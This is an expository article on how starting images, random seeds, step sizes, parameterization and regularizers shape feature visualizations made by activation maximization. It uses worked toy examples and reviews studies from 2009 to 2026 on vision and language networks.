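# How initialization and optimizer settings change feature visualizations

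## How a feature visualization is made and which settings can change it

A feature visualization is an image generated to make a chosen part of a neural network respond strongly. Researchers who study vision models treat the image as a picture of what that part detects. If it is full of curved lines, they conclude that the part detects curves. Activation maximization produces the image by changing an input step by step to strengthen the response. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method, which has become a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks.

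Another way to find out what part of a network responds to is to search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate it most. But photographs contain many things at once. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that when the top photographs show a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch matters. A synthesized image usually starts from random noise, so whatever appears in it should be there because the network responds to it.

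This inference is weaker than it looks because the image also depends on the recipe, which is the maker's choice of where the optimization starts, how large each step is, when to stop and which kinds of image to discourage.

### Units and their responses

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, becomes 150,528 numbers. These pass through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The formula is max(0, w·v + b), where v is the incoming values, w is the weights and b is the bias.

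Training sets the network's weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The response of any neuron, even the deepest, is therefore a fixed function a(x), where x is all the pixels of the image.

Many vision networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same set of weights at every position of the image. The grid of responses from one set of weights is called a channel. Researchers use "unit" for a channel as well as for a single neuron, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't trust your eyes*. It can also mean a class output, which is a classifier's final score for a category such as "zebra". For a channel, a(x) is usually the sum or the average over the grid. Recent work such as *SALVE* (2025) extends the method to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of simpler components.

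A visualization of a class output can maximize either the class's raw score or its probability. Classifiers turn raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, so the probability of "zebra" rises when the zebra score goes up, but also when the scores of all other classes go down. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) therefore maximized the raw score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, and found the images from the probability less striking. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also preferred raw scores, though they allowed that probabilities may just be harder to optimize. Nguyen and colleagues see a case for the probability, because maximizing the score for the hartebeest, an antelope, tends to excite the output for the impala as well. To find what is specific to the hartebeest unit, a researcher needs an objective that also keeps the other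 outputs low.

### The objective and the update rule

For every pixel value, calculus gives the rate at which the response changes when that value changes slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient, and backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients during training, delivers the list in one backward pass through the network. Training adjusts the weights. Activation maximization leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image:

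xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and ε is the step size. This method, called gradient ascent, changes each pixel in the direction that raises the response, and changes the pixels with the most influence the most. The run ends when the response reaches a threshold or stops rising, or after a preset number of steps.

On its own the rule works badly. Nguyen and colleagues show a run for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a classifier trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. The final image excited the unit strongly and CaffeNet classified it as a bell pepper, but to a human eye it is noise. Most recipes therefore subtract a penalty R(x), which grows as the image departs from what the researcher considers reasonable. The objective becomes

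maximize a(x) − λR(x)

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values as R. Twelve years later *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) starts from the same general formula. The update rule gains a second term:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · (∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ − λ · ∂R(xₜ)/∂xₜ)

For a neuron in the first layer, the problem can be solved by hand. Before the cut-off at zero, the neuron's response is w·x + b. Without a penalty there is no best image, because raising the contrast of a good image always increases the response. With the squared penalty, the gradient is w − 2λx, which is zero at x = w/(2λ). The best image is therefore a picture of the neuron's weights, and λ affects only its contrast. Every run with small enough steps converges to this image from any starting point.

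Deeper units have no such guarantee. Their response can have many local maxima, which are images where no small change increases the response, although a very different image may produce a higher one. A local maximum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given optimizer reaches it.

### What there is to set

The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) gives a typical recipe for visualizing the class outputs of the ImageNet classifier Inception-V3. The run starts from normally distributed noise at 224 by 224 pixels and takes 2,000 steps with a step size of 0.4. It applies a weight decay of 0.0001, smooths the image every fourth step, shifts it at random (a "jitter" of 26 pixels) and clips the pixel values to between 0 and 1.

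The starting image, usually noise, determines which basin the run begins in. Simonyan and colleagues started from an all-zero image, which was in effect the average training photograph because their network was built for images with that average subtracted. Others start from a single photograph, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) report in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that the result sometimes stays in the photograph's facet, meaning the same visual kind of input.

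The random seed fixes the starting noise and the random shifts, but it does not always fix the result. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, six runs from the same noise image with the same settings produced similar but different pictures of each class, and such variation remained even with a fixed seed for every random process. A likely cause is that parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding.

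The step size controls how far the image moves in response to one gradient, and researchers choose it by trial and error. Many recipes use Adam, which rescales the step in each coordinate according to recent gradients, so a step size of 0.4 has a different effect under Adam than under the plain update rule. Step sizes also vary widely among Adam users. When Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) compared visualization methods in *VITAL*, they ran their own method and two rivals at 1.0 and a third rival at 0.05. The step count determines how far the optimization has progressed when someone views the image.

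Parameterization means the coordinates in which the optimizer takes its steps. These can be pixel values or Fourier frequencies, the waves of different fineness that add up to the image. According to *Feature Visualization*, changing the coordinates doesn't move the optima, but it stretches and shrinks their basins, the regions of starting images that lead to each optimum. The same starting image may therefore lead to a different optimum.

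The last setting is the regularizer, which includes the penalty and anything else that steers the run towards some images and away from others, such as blurring or random shifts. Researchers do not always choose these individually; *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, uses a software library's default rotations, scalings and crops.

### A worked example with one pixel

Suppose an image consists of a single number x, and a unit responds to it with

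f(x) = max(1 − (x+1)², 1.5 − (x−2)²)

The graph has two hills. One peaks at x = −1 with a height of 1, the other at x = 2 with a height of 1.5, and they meet in a valley at about x = 0.417. The slope is −2(x+1) to the left of the valley and −2(x−2) to the right of it.

With a step size of 0.1, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to the top of whichever hill the run is on. A run that starts at 0 approaches −1, while one that starts at 1 approaches 2. Two researchers who differed only in their starting image would therefore report different preferred inputs for the same unit, and the one who started at 0 would miss the stronger one.

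A run that starts at −2.5 reaches the left-hand peak at −1 with a step size of 0.1, but settles at the right-hand peak at 2 with a step size of 0.99. The slope at −2.5 is 3, so the first step at 0.99 covers 2.97 and lands at 0.47, just beyond the valley. The run then overshoots the right-hand peak and swings back and forth across it, getting 2% closer with each step. Any step size below about 0.972 would have kept the run on the left.

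Stopping early has a milder effect. Starting from 0, five steps of size 0.1 move the run through −0.2, −0.36, −0.49 and −0.59 to about −0.67, where the response is 0.89. The run is still moving toward −1, so a visualization taken at this point shows an intermediate result.

Changing the coordinates can have the same effect as changing the step size. If x = 3.15u and the optimizer works on u, a step of size 0.1 in u moves x 3.15² times as far as before, or about 9.9 times. The run from −2.5 therefore jumps the valley again and ends at 2, even though the function, starting point and nominal step size are the same as in the run that ended at −1. With one pixel, changing the scale is equivalent to changing the step size. In a real image, the scale can differ for every frequency, which changes the basins in less obvious ways.

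Unlike the previous settings, a penalty moves the hills. Subtracting λx² with λ = 0.25 shifts the left peak to x = −0.8, with a height of 0.8, and the right peak to x = 1.6, with a height of 0.7. The left hill, previously the lower one, is now higher, even though the unit's own response is still 1.34 at x = 1.6 and only 0.96 at x = −0.8. The ranking flips as soon as λ exceeds 0.2, and nothing about the unit determines whether λ should be above or below that value. The starting point still determines which peak a run reaches, and a run from x = 1 still ends at the right peak, x = 1.6.

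When two images were made with the same objective but differ because of the starting point, step size or number of steps, you can compare their scores and keep the higher-scoring one. Changing the penalty changes the objective itself, so each image may be the best under its own objective, and running the optimization longer won't show which to keep.

Some settings that look like optimizer details also change which image counts as best. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, include random shifts and rotations in the objective by averaging the response over them. The best image is then the one with the highest average response, so an image that works only in one exact position scores lower. Their method also uses the parameterization to restrict which images are possible. It fixes the strength of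 every Fourier frequency at its average over natural photographs and optimizes only the phases, which are the positions of the waves, so it can't produce images with other frequency strengths.

Step size can also affect which image counts as best in the many recipes that have no explicit penalty and instead apply an operation, such as a blur, at every step. Nguyen and colleagues give the rule as xₜ₊₁ = r(xₜ) + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ, where r is the operation and ε is the step size. In the one-pixel example, if r multiplies x by 0.95, then at a step size of 0.1 it is exactly equivalent to the penalty 0.25x², and the left hill scores higher. At a step size of 0.2, the same shrinkage is equivalent to a penalty of only 0.125x², and the right hill scores higher, by 1.06 to 0.89.

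### From the picture to the claim

The settings matter more in some real networks than in others. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, pictures of ImageNet classes remained broadly stable and easy to recognize across a range of weight decays and regularizers. A larger change, to 768 by 768 pixels and 10,000 steps, had a visible effect. The picture for the lemon output then showed whole lemons and cut slices, near and far, on one grey background. The thesis attributes the variety to the image size and the richer detail to the step count, although the run changed both at once. The settings mattered much more for a network that told male from female patients in chest X-rays with about 80% accuracy. Its pictures varied greatly with step size, weight decay and jitter, and people could hardly interpret them. The thesis suggests this is because X-rays all look alike, so the features that separate them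 are subtle.

Researchers nevertheless base strong claims on these images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven arguments that certain units of the classifier InceptionV1 detect curves, and the first is feature visualization. They argue that it establishes a causal link because everything in the image was added to make the neuron fire more. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) applies the same reasoning to every pixel that differs from the starting noise, though it acknowledges that some patterns in its images probably lie outside the region that affects the unit.

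For the plain update rule with small steps, the reasoning is sound but limited. The run from 0 to −1 shows that −1 excites the unit, but something else might excite it more. With a penalty, even this limited reasoning fails. If the run starts at −1 with the penalty 0.25x², the penalty moves it to −0.8 and the response drops from 1 to 0.96.

Some of what appears in published visualizations comes from the method or the starting noise rather than the unit. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses two penalties, one of which promotes dark backgrounds, so a dark background in those pictures is not evidence about the unit. Görgün and colleagues observe that areas irrelevant to the target stay mostly unchanged during a run and are essentially leftover noise. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes features inside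 an image generator. One feature produced a clear human figure across several seeds at two of the three stages of generation where it is most active. At the third stage, the output was a plain image that resembled the steering prior, which is the assumption about images that the method brings in. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that activation maximization seeks the most favoured image of a distribution that the regularizer helps to define, and that artifacts can appear where that distribution departs from natural images.

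Even a perfect search would not fully support a claim about what a unit responds to, because a maximum is a single point. Knowing that f peaks at 2 with a height of 1.5 is not enough to infer the other hill at −1. Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest responses and the inputs that produce them, and uses these to predict its response to every other input. For any prediction method, there is a network unit with the same two extremes for which the worst error is at least half the difference between the highest and lowest responses, which is no better than guessing the midpoint every time.

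"This unit detects curves" describes how a unit responds to images in general. The evidence is one or a few images that a particular optimization procedure produced from a particular initialization, so the claim may partly reflect how the images were made rather than what the unit detects.

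## Random seeds: nine starts on small networks in 2009

The simplest way to test whether a picture's content comes from the starting noise is to repeat the run with different random seeds and keep everything else the same. Erhan and colleagues did this in the 2009 report that introduced activation maximization.

### The test and its result

The experiments used two kinds of network, deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders, each with three hidden layers and trained on unlabelled images. In a deep belief network, each layer learns the statistics of the layer below, and the network can generate images. In a stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer learns to restore an input from a corrupted copy. One training set held 2.5 million distorted versions of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, at 28 by 28 grey pixels. The other held 100,000 patches of natural images, at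 12 by 12 pixels.

Each run began with an image whose pixels were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. After every gradient step, the researchers rescaled the image to the average norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values) of the images in the dataset. This prevented a run from strengthening the response just by raising the contrast, and it made the final activations comparable. A run ended when the activation had almost stopped rising.

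The researchers tried nine starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations, although the report gives no activation values. This surprised the researchers, because the response of a third-layer unit is a complicated function that could have many peaks. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or unit responses in such networks tend to be "unimodal" (single-peaked). In the introduction they claim that the maximum was found reliably for all the starts, but in the results section they write "most". The report shows the nine solutions for only eight units, all in the third layer of the autoencoders.

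In another experiment in the report, the researchers switched one unit of a deep belief network permanently on and let the network generate images. With natural patches, each unit produced variations of a single pattern, but with digits, each seemed to produce one or two kinds of image. These images only show what tends to appear when the unit is on, so a second kind isn't necessarily a second peak. Still, one picture may not be enough to describe a unit that produces two kinds.

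When a unit's runs produce different results, Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging them, keeping the strongest one or displaying them all. Averaging is risky when the runs have reached different peaks. In the one-pixel example, averaging the peaks at −1 and 2 gives 0.5, where the response is −0.75. Keeping the strongest result avoids this problem but leaves out every other facet.

Even if all nine starts produce the same pattern, it may not be specific to the unit, because it could also excite half the layer. Erhan and colleagues therefore added a cross-activation check, in which they fed the pattern made for unit i back into the network and recorded how strongly it excited every other unit j. After correcting for units that respond to very many patterns, they found the highest values for patterns paired with their own units, so most patterns were fairly specific. However, Nguyen and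 colleagues warn in their 2019 survey that an image made for one unit sometimes excites another unit in the same layer even more.

### What nine agreeing runs establish

If a share p of all random starts leads to a different picture, the chance that none of n independent runs produces it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 and nine runs, this chance is 0.9⁹, or 39%. It takes 29 runs to bring it below 5%.

The same formula shows how large p could still be after n runs have agreed. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 28% for nine runs. If the share were larger, all nine runs would miss it less than 5% of the time.

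| Runs that all agree | Chance of missing a picture that 10% of starts produce | Largest share of starts that could lead elsewhere, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 9 | 39% | 28% |
| 29 | 5% | 10% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 5% |

These figures assume that all the starts agreed, but in 2009 only most of them did. Still, the evidence about units in general is stronger than the evidence about any one of them. If four units each had an alternative picture that 10% of starts produce, the chance that none of their 36 runs would find one is only about 2%. It was therefore reasonable to conclude from the test that units in these networks tend to have one dominant pattern, though it was weak evidence against a second pattern in any particular unit.

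A facet with a small p can still be important, because p measures only how often starts land in its basin. Its importance depends on how often and how strongly real images excite the unit through it, and on how the network uses the response. In the one-pixel example, if the starting values are spread evenly between −1 and 0.5, only 5.6% of them lie to the right of the valley. With small steps, all nine runs would end at −1 about 60% of the time, even though the peak at 2 is 50% higher.

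The random starting images in the 2009 test were fairly similar to one another. Uniform values between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so every image was mid-grey with some grain. As vectors, two such images are typically about 41 degrees apart, whereas two images of noise centred on zero would be nearly at right angles. Rescaling doesn't change these angles. All nine runs therefore began in the same part of image space, and a basin elsewhere could have had a p close to zero even if it mattered a lot to the network.

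The share also depends on the optimizer's coordinates, which affect the sizes of the basins. Still, p may be linked to the training data. In their 2016 work on facets, Nguyen and colleagues describe runs that began at photographs of cut or stuffed peppers and ended at whole ones. They suggest, as one of several explanations, that common facets may have larger basins.

### Larger images and networks

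In the same 2009 report, when Erhan and colleagues moved from patches of 12 by 12 pixels to 20 by 20, the optimization no longer converged to a single optimum. They attributed this to the greater complexity of the images, and thought it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit for larger images. The earlier agreement between random starts is best read as a historical result about small networks and very simple images.

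Later papers have nevertheless repeated the 2009 result as a general statement. The 2019 survey says that different random starts often converge to similar results, and cites the 2009 report and the 2016 paper on facets. The 2016 paper's statement about random starts in turn refers to the 2009 report.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) criticized the method for needing careful initialization and for giving no information about a unit's invariances, which are the changes to an image that leave the response the same. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues addressed the second criticism by starting from different random images and treating the variance of the results as information about what the unit ignores. Their network was close to AlexNet, an image classifier far larger than the 2009 networks, and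 took photographs of 227 by 227 pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes each grid of pictures for one of the deeper layers as four runs of the same optimization problem.

Using the variance this way makes sense if the runs reach similar activations. If one run ends at a much lower activation than the others, its picture may differ only because the optimizer got stuck. Several pictures can still show things that are absent from photographs. One channel in the network responds most strongly to dog faces but also to flowers. Yosinski and colleagues could see part of the flower response in the optimized images, but the nine photographs that excited the channel most contained no flowers.

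Runs with the same seed can also differ, as they did in the thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, which treats this variation as a useful way to explore what a unit has learned. A difference between two seeds is therefore evidence about the seed only if it is larger than the difference between two runs with the same seed.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) visualized seven regions of visual cortex as modeled by a network that predicts brain activity from video. They treated the average predicted activity of each region as the unit to visualize, and did not record brain responses to the finished images. They ran each region from five seeds, with identical settings and 3,000 steps per run. Changing the seed changed the layout but not the kind of picture. All five images for the fusiform face area, a region that responds preferentially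 to faces, had facial features in varying arrangements, and all five for the motion area MT showed sharp streaks.

Even when five runs agree, up to 45% of starts could still produce a different picture. The evidence for the face area is slightly weaker, because the published grid replaces one of its five images with the clearest face the method had ever produced. Consistent pictures were also not necessarily easy to interpret. The most consistent were those for the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, but they showed parallel straight lines that did not obviously look like either. Bladon and Bent were less comfortable interpreting this region than any other.

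Their data also allow a modern version of the cross-activation check. The image for the visual area V3 raised the predicted activity of V4 to 0.251 but that of V3 to only 0.179. The image for V2 excited V1 slightly more than V2 (0.158 versus 0.138). Two of the seven images therefore failed the check, even though the objective subtracted the average activity in the rest of the cortex. More seeds would not have exposed this problem, since different runs can produce the same image even when it excites a neighbouring region more than the target.

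Bladon and Bent argue against automatically keeping the strongest run, because the face image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. They recommend choosing representative images by inspection. But a researcher who expects a face and picks the most face-like image is partly selecting evidence to fit that expectation. Showing all the runs, the third option from 2009, avoids this problem.

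### Text inputs

Results differ much more between seeds when the input is text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An optimizer can't change a token slightly, so common methods replace one token at a time and use the gradient to shortlist replacements. The search can get stuck on a prompt when every one-token replacement makes it worse, even if replacing two tokens together would improve it.

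Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, optimized 12-token prompts to excite neurons in the language model Pythia-12B while keeping the text reasonably fluent. For one neuron in layer 10, they ran the optimization 60 times, changing only the random seed. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Counting only prompts that met a fixed standard of fluency, it ranged from 0 to 8.6.

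Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases to do with examples, such as "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and even the misspelling "exmaple". A researcher with a single run might have stopped at 2.4 and missed this pattern. Many other prompts produced activations up to 5, so the 60 runs support the claim that example phrases excite this neuron strongly, but not that it responds only to them. For a neuron in layer 3, even the strongest prompts had no clear theme and mixed list numbers, words for components and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues ran the method only once on each of six other neurons, so the prompts they print for those neurons deserve less trust.

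Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, separated the effect of the starting prompt from that of random choices made during the search. For 50 sparse-autoencoder features of the language model Gemma 2 2B, they ran the search three times from each of two starting prompts. The median gap between the best and worst runs from the same prompt was 0.20 times the highest activation in a text dataset, so random choices can affect the result substantially even when the start is fixed. They deliberately favoured features that are hard to optimize, so the gap may be smaller for typical features, but three runs probably understate the full range for each feature.

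Starting from a prompt written by a language model gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of the comparisons. Cardoso and colleagues also asked three raters how well optimized prompts revealed the pattern behind each feature. With the same search method, prompts with higher activations tended to get better ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. This somewhat supports keeping the strongest run for text, although the discarded runs may contain other facets.

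## Starting images: different photographs, different facets

Random noise images are so alike that dozens of runs may all produce the same facet. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues therefore started from averages of photographs, each chosen to steer the run towards a different facet. They suspected that ordinary runs produce muddled pictures because nothing determines which facet to draw. A classifier's bell pepper output has to respond to red and green peppers, whole and sliced, alone and in heaps, so a run from noise can start forming a red pepper in one corner and a green one in another. Starting from an average of similar photographs should steer the whole image towards one kind of pepper.

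### From photographs to starting images

The network was CaffeNet, an eight-layer relative of AlexNet. The last layer holds the 1,000 class outputs, and the two layers before it, fc6 and fc7, have 4,096 neurons each. For a class output, the procedure has six steps:

1. Run all the training photographs of the class, about 1,300, through the network and record the 4,096 responses in fc7 for each.
2. Compress each list of responses to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
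3. Place the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, an algorithm that puts photographs with similar lists close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which groups each photograph with the nearest of ten centres.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest each centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximization from each of the ten averages.

The ten runs differ only in their starting image. They share the same objective and the same regularizers, which are random shifts and a penalty on total variation (the differences between neighbouring pixels). Nguyen and colleagues also tried averaging 1, 50, 100 or 200 photographs and found that 15 worked best.

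Hidden units have no class labels, so for each unit the researchers took the 1,000 photographs or patches, out of 50,000, that activated it most and clustered them by the responses in the unit's own layer.

Ten pictures do not mean that a unit has ten facets, because k-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, even if all the photographs are of one kind. Nguyen and colleagues left the true number of facets per unit as an open problem.

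### What the pictures showed

The pictures for the bell pepper output included a single red pepper on white, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant and on a cutting board. For the movie theater output, some pictures showed rows of seats and a stage, and others showed the façade by day or night. The pictures for the bow tie output showed ties on a white background, on people and on cats.

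Nguyen and colleagues also showed four pictures for each of several example units in every layer. The units in layers 1 and 2 had no noticeable facets. From layer 3 onward, a unit's pictures differed, first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and in the deepest layers in the kind of scene. This fits the general finding that deeper units tolerate larger changes in the image. However, the researchers picked these units by hand to show variety, so the examples don't show how common facets are.

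The colours changed too. Earlier methods had given most classes similar backgrounds, but the new pictures had clear blue skies and recognizable underwater scenes. Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on classes that earlier papers had published, which guards against cherry-picking. They judged quality by eye and called the judgement subjective.

The same paper introduced a centre-biased regularizer to reduce another common fault, repeated fragments such as several lighthouses in one picture. It begins with heavy smoothing, which tends to leave one blurred object in the middle. It then reduces the smoothing and the step size over three phases of 150 steps, while concentrating the updates near the centre. Two final phases of 30 and 10 steps sharpen the result. The pictures had far fewer repeated fragments, though the method doesn't guarantee a single object. Adding the regularizer to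 the mean-image starts didn't substantially improve the pictures further, perhaps because an average of ImageNet photographs usually has a central object already.

### What the starting image leaves behind

Optimizing the milk can output from a random start with the centre-biased regularizer produced a milk can without any relevant surroundings. Starting from an average of 15 milk can photographs, which contained a blurry brown surface, produced a milk can on a table. The unit may respond to tables as well as cans, or the table may have developed from the brown surface because removing it would not have improved the objective.

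The second reading applies to facets that differ mainly in their backgrounds. The total variation penalty doesn't remove a plain background, because neighbouring pixels of the same colour have no difference to penalize. If the background doesn't affect the unit's activation either, the image keeps the background it started with, so starting once from blue and once from green makes the unit appear to have two facets.

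A small example shows how to tell a leftover from a facet. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, s for the shape of an object and c for the colour of its background, with −1 for blue and 1 for green. A "shape-only" unit responds with 1 − (s − 1)² and ignores the colour. A "two-colour" unit responds with 1 − (s − 1)² − (c² − 1)², which has one peak with a blue background and one with a green background. Gradient ascent with small steps gives these results:

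| Start (s, c) | Result for the shape-only unit | Result for the two-colour unit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −1), full blue | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (0, 1), full green | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, −0.2), faded blue | (1, −0.2) | (1, −1) |
| (0, 0.2), faded green | (1, 0.2) | (1, 1) |

From the full-colour starts, both units produce the same pair of pictures. Two obvious controls fail here, since the activation gained and the distance moved from the start are both 1 in all four runs. A small gain or short distance would suggest that the picture is mostly its starting image, but a large gain or distance doesn't show that every part of the picture matters to the unit.

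Fading the starting images distinguishes the two-colour unit from the shape-only unit. Optimizing for the two-colour unit increases the difference between the backgrounds from 0.4 to 2, while optimizing for the shape-only unit leaves the backgrounds unchanged. Editing the finished picture also distinguishes the units, because setting c to 0 cuts the two-colour unit's response from 1 to 0 but leaves the shape-only unit's at 1.

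A third control is to optimize an unrelated unit from the same starting image. If the brown surface in the milk can picture also survives a run for the ostrich output, its survival is weak evidence that the milk can output responds to it. The milk can output may still respond to the surface, just as the two-colour unit responds to a background that has no effect on the shape-only unit.

Comparisons between starting images, like those between random seeds, need repeated runs from the same start as a baseline, because Bladon and Bent also saw runs with identical seeds diverge.

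### How far the 2016 results answer the objection

One experiment by Nguyen and colleagues resembles the fading test, though they published neither activation gains nor distances from the starting image. They took two photographs from different clusters of a class, made eight blends between them, and ran the optimization from each. For the ostrich output, the results showed either large ostrich heads against a blue sky or distant ostriches on a grassy plain. If the background were only left over from the starting image, it should instead have changed gradually along the series. This is good evidence that the optimization has at least two separate basins for that unit.

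The series for the fishing reel output was less orderly. Its starting images ranged from a fisherman in the distance to a fish on grass. The first two led to a close-up of a reel, and the fisherman appeared only from the third, for reasons the researchers could not explain. From the fish images, the optimizer added more fish instead of reels. Because these extra fish weren't in the starting image, they are better evidence than the original fish that fish excite the reel output. In the third series, cut and stuffed peppers turned into whole ones. Three series judged by eye are not enough to show whether other units behave the same way.

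The recipe can also overwrite its starting image. When the researchers clustered the 1,000 photographs that most strongly activated the ostrich output, some clusters contained few or no ostriches, because only about 50 of the 50,000 photographs carry that label. A run that started from an average of photographs showing mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes still produced ostriches. Details also changed when the subject stayed the same. The cheeseburger and the milk can, for example, came out smaller than their outlines in the averages. The main subject of a picture is therefore unlikely to be just left over from the starting image, but a background could still be.

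The grocery store output is harder to interpret. CaffeNet's top labels for two of the pictures were "custard apple" and "fig", ahead of "grocery store". Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the method had found real facets, because many training photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit. But those runs started from averages of such photographs, so some of the fruit may be left over from the starting images.

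Hidden units in fc6 and fc7 showed the opposite problem. One fc6 unit responded to photographs of turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks, yet runs that started from very different average images all converged on something like a turtle wearing goggles. The method may have missed several facets, or the unit may detect one thing that all the photographs share, such as a circular outline. Two methods for highlighting the influential pixels did not show which explanation was right. Convergence from different photographs therefore does not prove that a unit has a single facet.

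*Feature Visualization* later credited the approach with limited success and favored adding a diversity term, which rewards a set of pictures for differing from one another. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about all diversity methods, including their own. They also asked how different two pictures must be, and by what measure, to count as different facets.

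### Networks trained to resist small changes

Another risk of starting from a photograph is that the picture hardly changes. Without a regularizer, the optimizer can alter a photograph of a school bus so that the network labels it "ostrich" while a person still sees a bus. Such an image is called an adversarial example.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested whether this behaviour depends on how the network was trained. They compared standard networks with adversarially trained, or "robust", ones. Standard training chooses the weights θ that minimize the average error L on the training images. Adversarial training minimizes the error after the worst small change δ to each image:

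minimize over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here y is the correct label and ‖δ‖ is the ordinary distance between the original and the changed image. The researchers set ε to 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by less than 0.008, or about two of the 255 brightness levels in a normal image file.

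They then maximized units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, starting from noise and from randomly chosen photographs. Each run took 200 steps with no blurring, random shifts or image penalty. They capped the distance from the starting image at 1,000, but this had no effect because two images of this size can be at most about 388 apart.

The published grids amount to the unrelated-unit control, because each row uses one starting image for several units and each column uses several starting images for one unit. In the robust network, the pictures in a column shared a recognizable concept whether the run began from noise or a photograph, and the photographs that most activated the unit contained the same concept. In the standard network, the activation also rose, but the pictures often looked like their starting images or contained unrecognizable patterns. Engstrom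 and colleagues judged by eye whether the pictures in a column shared a concept and gave no score for it.

Optimization could also add a feature to a photograph while keeping most of its content, if it stopped as soon as the chosen unit's response exceeded every other response in the layer. This method put stripes or red limbs on randomly chosen photographs.

The proposed explanation is that standard networks rely partly on patterns people can't see. The optimizer can raise a response using those patterns, which leaves the starting image visible. Adversarial training makes the network insensitive to small changes, so the optimizer has to make large, visible ones.

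In a separate experiment, Engstrom and colleagues altered one photograph, within a set distance limit, until the second-to-last layer responded to it much as it did to a different target photograph. A close match was possible near the original in the standard network, but in the robust network it required a change far larger than the ε of 3 used in training. This supports their explanation, although the experiment matched a whole layer's responses rather than maximizing a single unit.

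Engstrom and colleagues needed no hand-made image prior during the optimization, but training had already built one into the network. The robust network was trained to ignore changes that are small in pixel distance, a choice they describe as a human prior on the features. This training also produces a different network. On ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 classified 57.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly, against 76.1% for the standard one. A clear picture from the robust network therefore does not show what a unit in the standard network detects.

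The starting image still influenced the result when the classifier was robust. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used a robust classifier to generate many pictures of the same class in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). Maximizing a class score is deterministic, so they needed varied starting images to get varied pictures. They fitted a normal distribution to the photographs of each class, drew blurry random images from it, and maximized the class score within a limited distance of each one. They suggested that fitting several distributions per class would capture more of its variety, which is similar to the clustering idea of 2016.

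When Santurkar and colleagues used the classifier to sharpen small images, the results were visibly blocky. They attributed this to the starting image, a crude enlargement of the small one. Here too they limited how far the result could move from the starting image, so some traces of it were to be expected.

### Accentuating a photograph

In 2022, *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) still described changes made with a non-robust classifier as imperceptible and meaningless. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) obtained visible, recognizable changes from standard networks, mainly InceptionV1, by changing the recipe instead of the training. It starts from a photograph x₀ and solves

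maximize a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

where a is the unit's response, h is the list of responses in an earlier layer, and τ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images. The penalty grows as the network's internal response to the picture moves away from its response to the photograph. Each step averages over 16 random crops, and the optimizer works in Fourier frequencies.

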